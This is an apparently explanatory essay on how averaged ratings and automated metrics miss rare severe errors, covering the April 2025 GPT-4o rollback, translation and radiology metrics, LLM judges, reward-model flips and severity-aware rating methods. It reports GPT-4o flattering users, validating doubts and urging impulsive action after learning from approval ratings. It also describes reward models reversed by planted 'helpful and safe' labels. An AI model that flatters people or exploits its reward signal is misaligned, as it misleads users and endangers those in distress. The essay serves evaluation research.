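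OpenAI could fill this gap at modest cost. GPT-5 produced 660 outputs, three for each of the 220 tasks, and about 256 of them would have won or tied at the reported rate. At $86 per review, grading those 256 would cost about $22,000 and would show how often experts prefer work that another expert considers catastrophic. Grading the professionals' 220 pieces of work would cost another $19,000 and would show how often professionals produce catastrophic work themselves.

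## Systems trained or released on overall ratings

Developers use overall ratings to train models, to build automated metrics that imitate those ratings, and to help decide whether to release an update. If raters miss or forgive an error, a system that learns from their ratings can overlook it too. But a trained model can also overlook errors that its raters penalised. It matters where a fault began, because better ratings would help in the first case but do little in the second.

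### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began fully withdrawing the update four days later.

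According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such updates with several reward signals, which score responses in different ways. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the model probably learned some of its sycophancy from users' ratings. OpenAI describes its assessment as early, though, and the same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

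In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that GPT-4o learned to score well on it too easily. Lambert also cites a suggestion by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as happens with ChatGPT's thumbs buttons.

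Before the launch, OpenAI's test results for maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly raised sycophancy, and none of the pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

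OpenAI gave aggregate approval more weight than its testers' qualitative warning. An A/B test produces a number, and "slightly off" is hard to weigh against a number. Lambert thinks that researchers habitually trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and that with so many measurements it is easy to assume they cover everything. The testers' objection was never part of an average, unlike the careful rater's objection in the earlier example of five raters and the Ellesby summary, which was hidden by averaging.

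Sycophancy in this case was a frequent trait, not a rare error diluted by averaging. Users liked it, so it probably raised the average rating, and counting their approval more carefully would have led to the same launch.

Some of the harm may still have been rare. Flattery about a holiday plan does little damage, but encouraging someone in distress to act on impulse could do a lot. Lambert wonders whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the average hid a severe failure in a minority of conversations. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of conversations that went badly, so it can't show whether this happened.

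### What OpenAI promised

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let more people test models before release. The fuller account of 2 May added several commitments:

- OpenAI would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and improve its other tests.
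- It would give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The first commitment matters most for severe errors. Before making it, OpenAI had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. A model that invented more facts than its predecessor could therefore have been released because its approval ratings were good. A veto prevents this only if someone notices the problem and the company decides how much unease is enough to stop a launch. The commitment is also hard to check from outside, because a launch that OpenAI cancelled over its testers' doubts might leave no public trace.

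### How a translation metric learns from people

Human evaluation is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so developers of translation systems rely heavily on automated metrics. Many of these are neural networks trained on human scores. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google built from its language model Gemma 3. It takes the source text, the translation and, if available, a human reference translation, and outputs a single number.

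MetricX-25 was trained in two stages. The first used overall scores from 0 to 100, given mostly by non-expert raters at WMT between 2015 and 2023. The second used an equal mix of those scores and professional translators' MQM scores. A label in the input specifies which kind of score to predict.

The researchers also trained versions on only one kind of score, a fairly direct test of how training scores affect a metric. The table shows how well two of these versions agreed with WMT's 2024 MQM ratings, as a percentage.

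| Languages | Single translations, trained on overall scores | Single translations, trained on MQM | Whole systems, trained on overall scores | Whole systems, trained on MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 50.4 | 54.7 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| English to Spanish | 68.5 | 68.8 | 82.1 | 78.6 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 54.5 | 56.4 | 92.6 | 89.9 |

Training the metric on overall scores made it slightly worse at judging single translations but no worse at ranking systems. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The professionals' overall scores in the study by Freitag and colleagues showed a similar pattern. A metric can therefore rank systems very well and still misjudge a single translation with a severe error, such as one that reverses a verdict.

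When a metric is trained to minimise its average error, learning to detect rare errors reduces that average very little, even if raters score them perfectly. Suppose that one training segment in 1,000 reverses the meaning of its source and that raters take off 5 points each time. A metric that ignores all these reversals adds 0.025 to its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its predictions and the correct scores. Being wrong by about 0.16 points on every segment would add the same amount.

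Juraska and colleagues partly address this by adding artificial bad translations of kinds that are too rare in WMT's ratings. These include fluent text unrelated to the source and translations with missing content or punctuation.

### Wrong names, wrong people and missing negations

Researchers test these metrics by planting errors, as they do with human raters. *ACES* (2022) was an early collection of such tests. COMET-22 is a widely used metric trained on overall ratings. *ACES* (2023) reports that it had a correlation of 0.40 on mistranslations, which means it scored the correct version higher roughly 70% of the time.

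Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, tested newer metrics on 1,031 pairs of translations that differed by one error. The error closest to the Ellesby swap replaced one person with another, turning "He might occupy the place of a prince" into "I might occupy the place of a prince". Such errors strongly affected the scores of MetricX-24, the predecessor of MetricX-25, but barely affected COMET's. No metric reliably detected a wrong title, such as a king in place of a duke, or a wrong tense. The researchers suspect that MetricX-24 did best overall because of the artificial examples in its training.

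The test probably makes some metrics look worse than they are. The researchers standardised each metric's score changes, so zero normally stands for the metric's average change, not for no change. COMET's scores fell very sharply when a translation was in modern Chinese instead of English, which raises its average drop. A negative figure for wrong titles therefore may not mean that COMET scored the wrong title higher. Comparing a metric's figures for different errors is safer, and it suggests that MetricX-24 deducted less for a wrong rank than for a wrong person.

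MetricX-24 had the opposite problem, scoring translations very leniently when they were in modern Chinese instead of English. No competent rater would overlook that error, so the metric can't have learned this leniency from careful ratings. Quinjica and colleagues describe it as a known weakness of metrics that rely on multilingual encoders, which are networks that process many languages together.

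The evidence that metrics miss swapped names is weaker than it looks. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) conclude that every metric they tested has a blind spot for swapped names. They planted errors in the human reference and checked whether a translation's score fell when the metric compared it with the faulty reference. When they swapped names, chrF scores, which are based on shared strings of characters, rose by 43 points on a 100-point scale. Changing a few names should make a reference less like an ordinary translation, so the rise suggests a problem in how they constructed those references.

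REBEAL also reversed the meaning of references by adding or removing a negation. This lowered MetricX-24's scores by an average of 1.2 points, about the MQM penalty for one minor error. Typos lowered them by 8.1 points, but affected between 30% and 90% of the reference. MetricX-24 also received the source, which still supported the translation, so ignoring a false reference would have been correct. The experiment is therefore a better test of resistance to bad references than of penalties for bad translations.

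Other evidence on reversed meaning is mixed. A manual comparison in *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found that automated metrics' scores usually matched people's when a translation gave the opposite meaning. But when one wrong key word changed the whole meaning, the metrics often gave much higher scores than people did, because almost everything else in the sentence was right. People noticed these errors and scored them low, so this failure arose in the metrics. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that COMET's scores dropped sharply for planted negations in Tamil and Telugu but stayed stable in the other Indian languages tested.

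Because of such doubts, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to check whether translations kept their negations, and found that the translation models it tested mostly did keep them. If reversals are now rare, a metric that misses them will still rank systems about right, but it will fail on the translations where the reversal matters. Wrong numbers are easier to detect separately. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of operating manuals for farm machinery, notes that simple rule-based checks find errors in numbers and units with high precision.

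Some metrics mark errors and their severity instead of giving only a score. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared these marks with a human rater's, giving half credit when the severity was wrong. The best metric's average F1 score was 13%, while a second human rater scored 47%. The gap was much smaller for some language pairs, such as English to Chinese, where the second human scored 12% and the best metric 9%. In such cases, the metrics may score low because human raters disagree with one another about the errors.

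### Radiology reports

*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the main test in medicine of whether metrics distinguish dangerous errors from harmless differences. It uses 400 clinician-checked pairs of chest X-ray reports, each an original and a rewrite. Half of the rewrites contain a clinically significant error, such as moving rib fractures from the left side to the right or changing a 3 cm mass to 8 cm. The other half make a harmless change, such as "3-cm lesion" for "3-cm mass".

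A good metric would give low scores to the first kind of rewrite and high scores to the second. These are the average scores of five of the nine metrics:

| Metric | What it compares | Dangerous errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared words | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of words in context | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| RadGraph | Findings and how they relate | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| CheXbert | 14 disease labels | 87.7 | 90.4 |
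| GREEN | Errors that a language model identifies | 74.3 | 74.8 |

Seven of the nine metrics gave higher average scores to the dangerous reports. The design exaggerates this result, because the researchers kept most of the surrounding text in the dangerous pairs and often removed it from the harmless ones. A metric that measures overlap will score a long report with one changed word higher than a short, reworded phrase.

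CheXbert gave an average score of 99.9 to reports that named the wrong location, because its labels record which disease is present but not where. Neither BLEU nor CheXbert is trained on overall ratings of reports, so their weaknesses come from what they compare. GREEN, the metric most similar to a modern automated judge, scored dangerous and harmless changes almost equally.

Better training data would be hard to collect, because specialists disagree too. Li, Li and colleagues reanalysed an older dataset in which six radiologists had counted significant and insignificant errors. For significant errors, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the type of error and the set of reports. The scores of a metric trained on one radiologist's counts could therefore differ from another radiologist's counts without the metric being faulty.

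### How far automated judges agree on severity

An automated judge can notice an error and still deduct too little, as GPT-4 did in Wu and Aji's experiment. When researchers examined judges' mistakes by hand for *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of chatbots' memory, they also found that a judge often recognised that an answer was imperfect but treated it as incomplete when its content was fundamentally wrong. Of DeepSeek-R1's important mistakes, 77% were too generous, while 64% of those made by POLLUX, a Russian judge, were too strict.

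Judges also differ widely in how harsh they are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had several models mark student essays. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. On another set of essays, the models' average marks were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while pairs of trained human raters differed by about 1%. A judge's general harshness may not change the ranking if the same judge marks every system, but it does matter if a developer uses a fixed cut-off, such as blocking any answer with a harm score above 0.4.

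Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, used that kind of cut-off for medical advice. Five fairly small models scored 2,849 answers for seven kinds of harm, from 0 to 1, and an answer counted as critical if the median score for any kind reached 0.4. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. The highest was between Gemma 3, the harshest judge, and Ministral, the most lenient, although Gemma's average score was more than twice as high. The two agreed better on which answers were worse than on how bad they were. (Ministral had also written the answers, which may explain its leniency.)

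Another judge, OLMo, gave one of three scores 98.5% of the time, which leaves little room to distinguish a serious error from a catastrophic one. No doctors scored the answers, so the study can't show which judge was right. Using the median keeps one erratic judge from skewing the result, but it also discards the score of a single judge that correctly spots a dangerous dose.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is:

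n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. The result stays below 5 no matter how many judges a developer adds. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis didn't account for these shared errors.

### Reward models that reverse a correct preference

A fault in a reward model can spread to every model that a developer trains with it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) started with pairs of answers that reward models had ranked correctly and looked for small changes that would reverse the ranking.

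One question was when the American Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The reward model correctly preferred 2 August 1776 to 4 July. The researchers then added a line to the correct answer warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and a line to the wrong answer describing it as helpful and safe. The model then preferred the wrong date. In other cases, they had GPT-4o replace the words that most affected the reward model's score with words of similar meaning, and repeated this until the preference changed.

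The researchers searched for changes that would reverse the reward model's ranking, so their examples don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The warning is also a debatable test, since a person who didn't know the date might change their mind too. Rewording is a cleaner test. In one pair, the better answer suggested breathing exercises to a user who drank to feel better, and the worse one expressed pleasure that the user was enjoying alcohol. The rewording didn't change the advice in either answer, but the reward model switched to the worse one. It had ranked the original pair correctly, so the human preference behind that ranking was not the problem.

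## Asking raters how much an error matters

A rater who rejects the fluent Ellesby summary because it names the wrong payer usually has nowhere to say that this mistake matters more than clumsy prose. Several kinds of question would let the rater say so:

| Method | Question for the rater | What the data record | Where it can restore lost weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | What is the most you would pay to get the better answer? | An amount of money | Deducting and averaging |
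| Graded preference | Is it slightly better, better or much better? | One of a few grades | Deducting, up to the top grade |
| Severity label | How serious is this error, or the harm this answer could do? | A level, for a passage or a whole answer | Deducting, once someone gives each level a weight |
| Standard gamble | What risk of this error would you accept for slightly better writing? | A probability | Deducting and averaging |

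None of these questions helps a rater who hasn't noticed the error, so they work best alongside measures that help raters find it.

### Naming a price

Whitfill and Slocum hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who had labelled chatbot answers before. For each pair of answers, the rater put the better one on top and typed the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other. At any higher price, the instructions explained, they would rather keep the money and take the worse answer. This produced more than 25,000 judgements, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and an amount. (For some pairs, raters instead compared the improvement with a reference improvement worth 1.)

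The raters estimated that naming a price added 6% to 10% to the time they spent on each pair, though nobody timed them. The method still seems cheap. If an ordinary comparison takes three minutes and raters earn roughly $15 an hour, 25,000 comparisons cost about $19,000, and naming prices would add between $1,100 and $1,900.

To train on prices, the developer looks for scores that make the following quantity as small as possible, added up over all pairs:

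(score of better answer − score of worse answer − price)²

Suppose a rater would pay 3 for a correct verdict and 0.2 for a smoother sentence, and the model's scores currently differ by 1 in both pairs. The verdict pair adds 4 to the total squared error and the sentence pair adds 0.64, so training concentrates on the verdict. It also narrows the gap in the sentence pair from 1 toward 0.2. Bradley-Terry training would treat the pairs identically and widen both gaps. Some raters spend imaginary money more freely than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's prices by the standard deviation of that rater's prices.

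They prove that this method always selects the developer's preferred model if it has accurate prices for every possible pair. Their impossibility theorem shows that no method can guarantee this from choices alone.

### Do the prices help?

A model trained on prices predicted raters' prices on held-out pairs with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that prices contain information that choices lack, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because only the first model was trained to minimise squared error. If the choice-trained model's predictions were as large as the real prices, on average, but unrelated to them, replacing every prediction with zero would halve the squared error without adding any information. A model trained on shuffled prices would have been a better comparison.

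A more direct test used pairs of simplified models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that prices alone were right in 32 and choices alone in four, while the rater liked both models equally in the other 12. This is good evidence that prices help with trade-offs between prompts, although the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

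They also trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, on the real data:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighting pairs by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighting pairs by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
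| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 33.3% | 33.7% |

The model trained on prices did no better overall, but, as one would hope, it did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style. The differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. Both style figures are multiples of one-ninth, so there may have been very few style pairs. Arena-Hard normally has 500 prompts, which would make the difference there about ten wins, and chance could explain that.

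The results also depend heavily on how far training lets the model drift from its starting point. Across three settings, the price-weighted figure for the model trained on prices ranged from 28% to 76%, and it was higher each time than the figure for the model trained on choices.

In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the "true" values, training on the exact differences in value produced answers worth 50% more on average than training on choices. This shows what accurate estimates of these differences could achieve, but real raters don't estimate them accurately.

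### Prices for errors that nobody noticed

The prices in this study were hypothetical, and nobody paid them. Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental economics research which found that real and hypothetical prices usually differ little. But the question asks what an answer is worth to the rater, and a rater pricing an answer about a drug dose isn't the patient. A developer who cares about patients could ask what the rater would pay on a patient's behalf.

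The data also contain few extreme prices. In Whitfill and Slocum's hypothetical example, avoiding a medical error was worth 500 times as much as a small improvement. The real prices cluster more tightly than they would under the Bradley-Terry model, with fewer very high ones. The pairs came from general chatbot conversations, so perhaps few of the answers were dangerous. Raters may also have missed the dangerous ones or hesitated to type a large number. We can't tell which, because nobody separately checked the answers for severe errors.

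The formula itself would give an extreme price a lot of influence. If 999 pairs had a price of 1 and one had a price of 100, that one pair would initially contribute ten times as much squared error as all the others combined.

A rater who misses the error will pay nothing to remove it, and may pay for the summary that contains it. Suppose five raters price the two Ellesby summaries. Four miss the swap and would each pay 50p to get the fluent summary instead of the accurate one. The fifth spots it and would pay £10 to get the accurate one. The accurate summary loses the vote four to one, but the average price favours it by £1.60. Prices therefore let one rater who spots the error outweigh four who miss it, although the average is still only about a sixth of what that rater would pay.

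Whitfill and Slocum's training data can't benefit in this way within a single pair, because only one rater priced each pair. If that rater were chosen at random from these five people, there would be a four-in-five chance that the data recorded the reversed verdict as worth an extra 50p. When the researchers had several raters judge the same small set of pairs, the raters agreed about 67% of the time. Raters also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, so a rater who spots an error that others miss has a reason not to report it.

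### Slightly better or much better

Grades are easier to give than prices. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had raters say whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or that they were unsure). It then added a margin to the usual training formula:

loss = −log σ(gap − margin)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve described earlier. Without a margin, training barely widens the gap once it reaches 3, because the model already predicts that 95% of people would choose the better answer. With a margin of 3 for "significantly better", the formula gives 50% for the same gap, so training keeps widening it.

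The margin made Meta's reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and a larger margin improved accuracy further. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models because the benefit shrank as the data grew. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers most commonly reduce grades to a chosen and a rejected answer. Meta's decision is weak evidence about severe errors, because a reward model could get much better at handling them with little change in its average accuracy.

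Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released a public dataset of graded preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters first scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. They then compared two answers, choosing one of three grades of preference for either answer or "neither response is valid", and explained their choice in writing. Three to five people usually judged each pair, so this method costs much more than collecting a single vote.

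The top grade doesn't measure severity, because the guidelines tell raters to choose "much better" both when only one answer is correct and when there are major differences in readability and formatting. An answer with a reversed verdict and one with a bad layout can therefore lose by the same grade. Pairs in which both answers were invalid did not go into the training data, so a reward model can't learn from them which invalid answer is worse.

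The way the researchers combined grades could also discard the grade of the one rater who noticed an error. For each pair, they averaged only the three most similar grades. Suppose three of four raters miss the Ellesby swap and grade the fluent summary as slightly better, slightly better and better (1, 1 and 2). The fourth notices it and grades the accurate summary as much better (−3). The procedure drops the −3, averages the rest and records the fluent summary as slightly better.

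Wang and colleagues also removed pairs on which even the three closest grades were far apart. These steps raised agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of what they removed was probably noise, but grades from a careful minority of raters would look the same as noise.

To use the grades, they multiplied the ordinary loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. If 1% of pairs contain a severe error and the rest differ slightly, the severe errors get 2.9% of the total weight instead of 1%. That is an improvement, but no error can count more than three times as much as a slight difference in taste.

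On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, this method scored 92.7%, compared with 91.5% for a model that ignored the grades. Llama 2's margin also scored 91.5%. A model trained only on the 1 to 5 helpfulness scores did slightly better than any of these, at 93.0%. The correlation between the grades and the differences in helpfulness scores was 0.90, so the grades mostly repeat information that two overall ratings already provide. (Starting from the model trained on scores and then training it on grades gave 93.7%.)

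### Letting the data set the distances

Multiplying by 1, 2 and 3 assumes that "much better" means three times as much as "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the distances between grades from the data. Its model learns thresholds on the gap between two answers' scores. Suppose "slightly better" starts at a gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3. For a gap of 2, the model predicts that 27% of raters will say "much better", 35% "better" and 20% "slightly better". The remaining 18% would call it a tie or prefer the other answer. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together until the predicted grades fit the real ones.

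The researchers compared their best version with three older methods, using three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. In their published tables, it beat all three in seven of the 12 comparisons. On 448 new pairs, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time.

The paper also reports an 87% reduction in "error severity", but there the term means how far the reward model's score for the worse answer exceeds its score for the better one. By this measure, a model that slightly prefers a fatal dose to a safe one makes a less severe error than a model that strongly prefers the less neatly formatted of two correct tables.

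The 87% reduction is also an imperfect measure of misranking, because it depends on the scale of the model's scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten would make every error ten times as "severe" without changing any ranking. Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large thresholds during training, which probably keeps the scores on a smaller scale too, so some of the reduction may come from the scale. The number of misranked pairs doesn't depend on scale, and it fell from 433 to 282.

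Grades may also be less useful than simpler signs of how strong a preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on pairs that four people had each judged, using different signals to rank the pairs by strength. Using the raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised the score on a later version of RewardBench by 0.6 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, a difference that could be due to chance. Using agreement among the four raters raised it by 3 points. Response time, which sometimes indicates how easy a choice is, was not a useful signal.

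Relying on agreement between raters is worrying for severe errors, because people agree more readily about a typo than about a reversed verdict. It still helps average accuracy, because most pairs aren't like the Ellesby one.

### Labels for harm

A severity label records how serious an error or its consequences are, rather than which of two answers is better. In translation, raters using MQM and Error Span Annotation already give these labels to the passages they mark. A developer could collect the same labels for chatbot answers, and the reward model would then learn which words caused the problem and how serious it was.

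Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, put labels on whole answers. With help from an AI system, 28 full-time annotators judged 265,000 pairs of questions and answers. They marked each one as safe or unsafe, chose from 19 categories of harm, and gave unsafe ones a level:

| Level | Typical harm | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, without breaking the law | Simple personal measures |
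| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly including death | Government or professional help |
| Severe | Large-scale casualties, economic losses or environmental damage affecting groups | National or international resources |

A recommendation that kills one patient could therefore be rated only moderate on this scale, although it would be severe on the medical scales described earlier. These levels suit a company that wants to know whether its chatbot might help someone start an epidemic, but they are much less suitable for a hospital. The Ellesby summary would probably be rated safe.

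The researchers trained a filter on these labels. It distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy, but it assigned the correct severity level to only 64% of severe cases and 47% of minor ones, compared with 85% of moderate ones. It may still have flagged some of the misclassified severe cases at a lower level.

Ji and colleagues didn't use the levels when they trained language models. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and the second was trained only on whether an answer was safe or unsafe and which of two answers was more harmful. Separating the questions seemed to help. One of the language models gave a less harmful answer than its untrained version 94% of the time, compared with 89% when raters had combined helpfulness and harm in a single choice. It also became more helpful. However, the training method changed along with the data,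 so separating the questions may not account for all of the improvement.

The annotators earned about $8 to $9 an hour, so even at a minute per answer, 265,000 labels would cost more than $35,000. The labels also aren't entirely reliable. *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a different safety policy to the data and found that labels changed mostly in borderline cases, where an answer gave neutral facts that could help someone cause harm. It also notes that trained annotators were inconsistent and that some categories overlap.

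### The standard gamble

Decision theory can measure severity without a top grade or a price. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, numbers can represent how much that person values each outcome. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) applies these axioms to systems that write text, treating each system as a lottery because a user never knows which output will come next.

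The standard gamble depends on the axiom of continuity. Under this axiom, if someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a terrible one, there must be some gamble between the good and terrible outcomes that they like exactly as much as getting the middling one for certain. The researcher varies the odds of the gamble until the person has no preference between the two.

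Health economists use this method to value illnesses. They ask someone to imagine living with a chronic condition and being offered a treatment that either restores full health or kills immediately. If the person finds having the treatment and living with the condition equally appealing when the treatment has a 90% chance of success, living with the condition is worth 0.9 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

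For AI output, the gamble could use the publisher's choice between systems A and B. B's summaries are always 0.05 points worse than A's ordinary ones, but A occasionally reverses a verdict. The rater says how often A could do this before they would switch to B. If the answer is once in 1,000 summaries, the two losses must be equal:

0.05 = 1/1,000 × cost of a reversed verdict

The deduction for the reversed verdict is therefore 50 points. It would be 5 points if the rater would accept the error once in 100 summaries, and 500 if only once in 10,000. None of these deductions fits on a scale from 1 to 5.

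The question also tells raters what the error is, so their judgment doesn't depend on whether they would have noticed it. Someone still has to find the reversed verdicts in A's real output before the 50 points can affect its score. But raters need only a few gamble questions for each type of error, not one for each answer, so the gamble should take little time.

The main difficulty is that people who read about small odds tend to give them too much weight, as in the gambling experiments. A rater who treats 1 in 1,000 as if it were 5 in 1,000 would appear to consider an error a 50-point loss when they actually consider it a 10-point loss. A researcher can check for this by asking about guaranteed losses of several sizes and seeing whether the implied loss from the error stays the same.

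Another option is to avoid small probabilities by working up to severe errors in steps. Suppose a rater considers a 10% chance of a moderate error as bad as a certain loss of 0.5 points, which makes the moderate error equivalent to a loss of 5 points. If they also consider a 10% chance of a severe error as bad as a certain moderate error, the severe error is equivalent to a loss of 50 points. However, a mistake at the first step carries over to the second. If the first answer should have been 20%, both losses are twice as large as they should be.

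Some people won't accept any risk of a fatal error. Their answers can't be converted into a number of points, but a developer can still use them by treating that error as a reason to reject a system outright.

Nobody seems to have published a study that uses the standard gamble to value errors in AI text. Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices as an idea for future work. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a study of how machines can learn people's attitudes to risk, asked 15 people eight standard-gamble questions, but none were about text.

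Ethayarajh and Jurafsky come closest. They had 90 crowd workers read five stories from each system and estimate the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another, instead of averaging ratings of single outputs. The workers' estimates matched all five results the researchers expected, such as larger versions of GPT-3 beating smaller ones, while ratings from 1 to 5 matched only two.

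Their question lets each reader decide how much a bad failure matters. But the researchers acknowledge that it measures the reader's confidence rather than the size of the difference. A reader who sees five stories also has only about a 5% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 outputs. Telling readers the measured failure rate before asking the question would fix that, but might lead them to overweight the failure.

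### Helping raters find the error

Warren and colleagues found that raters can penalise errors heavily once they know about them. Finding the errors is often harder, but several methods can help raters do this.

Hiring experts helps if they check carefully, but most of the doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues did not. Expertise matters most for errors that non-experts can't recognize, such as a plausible but wrong dose.

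Raters need the source to catch errors like the Ellesby swap. Wang and colleagues told their raters to search the internet when unsure whether an answer was correct, but a confident, fluent falsehood doesn't make people unsure. A developer could instead put the relevant passage next to each claim and require the rater to confirm that they match. The rater also has to understand the passage, since most of the museum visitors who had the original Spanish in front of them couldn't use it.

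Marking errors before scoring makes raters look at individual claims, but only if they take their time. The slower evaluators of the Russian translations marked far more major errors, and at $15 an hour their extra time would raise the cost of a segment from about 14 cents to 62 cents. Paying for that time probably helps catch severe errors more than asking someone who has spent half a minute on the text for a price or a grade.

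AI systems can reduce this work by choosing what people check. At the rates Li and colleagues found for GPT-4, a person would check the roughly 105 summaries in every 1,000 that it flagged and could dismiss the false alarms, but would not see the 28 inconsistent summaries it missed. If the person also read 100 of the unflagged summaries, they should find about three of those 28, enough for a rough estimate of how many remain.

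Ji and colleagues report that combining human and AI annotation made their labels more consistent. That doesn't prove the labels were more accurate, because people who all accept the same wrong suggestion will also agree.

A developer could also have one group look for errors and another decide how much each one matters. The second group would see the error marked and explained before naming a price or answering a question about a gamble. Pointing an error out may make it seem more important than it is, so the developer should mark trivial errors in the same way and check that raters still price them low. In the Ellesby example, if all five raters knew about the swap and agreed with the careful one, the average price of the accurate summary would rise from £1.60 to £10.

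## Scores and training objectives that make severe errors count

After raters label the severe errors, evaluators must decide how those labels should change a system's score, and developers must decide how they should change its training. The main options are weights, vetoes, tail measures (calculated from only the worst outputs) and limits on harm. The table applies them to the publisher's choice between two systems. System A averages 4.30 on ordinary summaries but makes a severe error in 1% of its outputs, while system B averages 4.25 and makes no severe errors.

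| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct 5 points for each severe error | 4.25 | 4.25 | Tie |
| Deduct 50 points for each severe error | 3.80 | 4.25 | B |
| Give 0 to any summary with a severe error, then average | 4.26 | 4.25 | A |
| Reject a system if over 0.5% of its outputs have severe errors | Rejected | 4.25 | B |
| Average only the worst 10% of outputs | 2.8 | 3.0 | B |
| Limit average harm, then choose the better writer | Within limit | Within limit | A |

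(The last two rows use invented figures that appear below.)

### Weights

B scores higher than A only if A loses more than 5 points for each severe error. A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't allow a deduction that large, but a severity weight does. If the weight is 50 points, one reversed verdict cancels the points from about a dozen good summaries.

*WHBench* (2026), a benchmark of answers about women's health, shows how much a real ranking can depend on the weight given to severe errors. It reports each model's overall score out of 100 and the share of its responses that were unsafe, through either bad advice or an omission. The last column below deducts 50 points for each unsafe response, on top of any penalty already in the score.

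| Model | Overall score | Unsafe responses | After a further 50-point deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1 | 12.8% | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1 | 27.0% | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.8 | 47.5% | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.7 | 32.6% | 48.4 |
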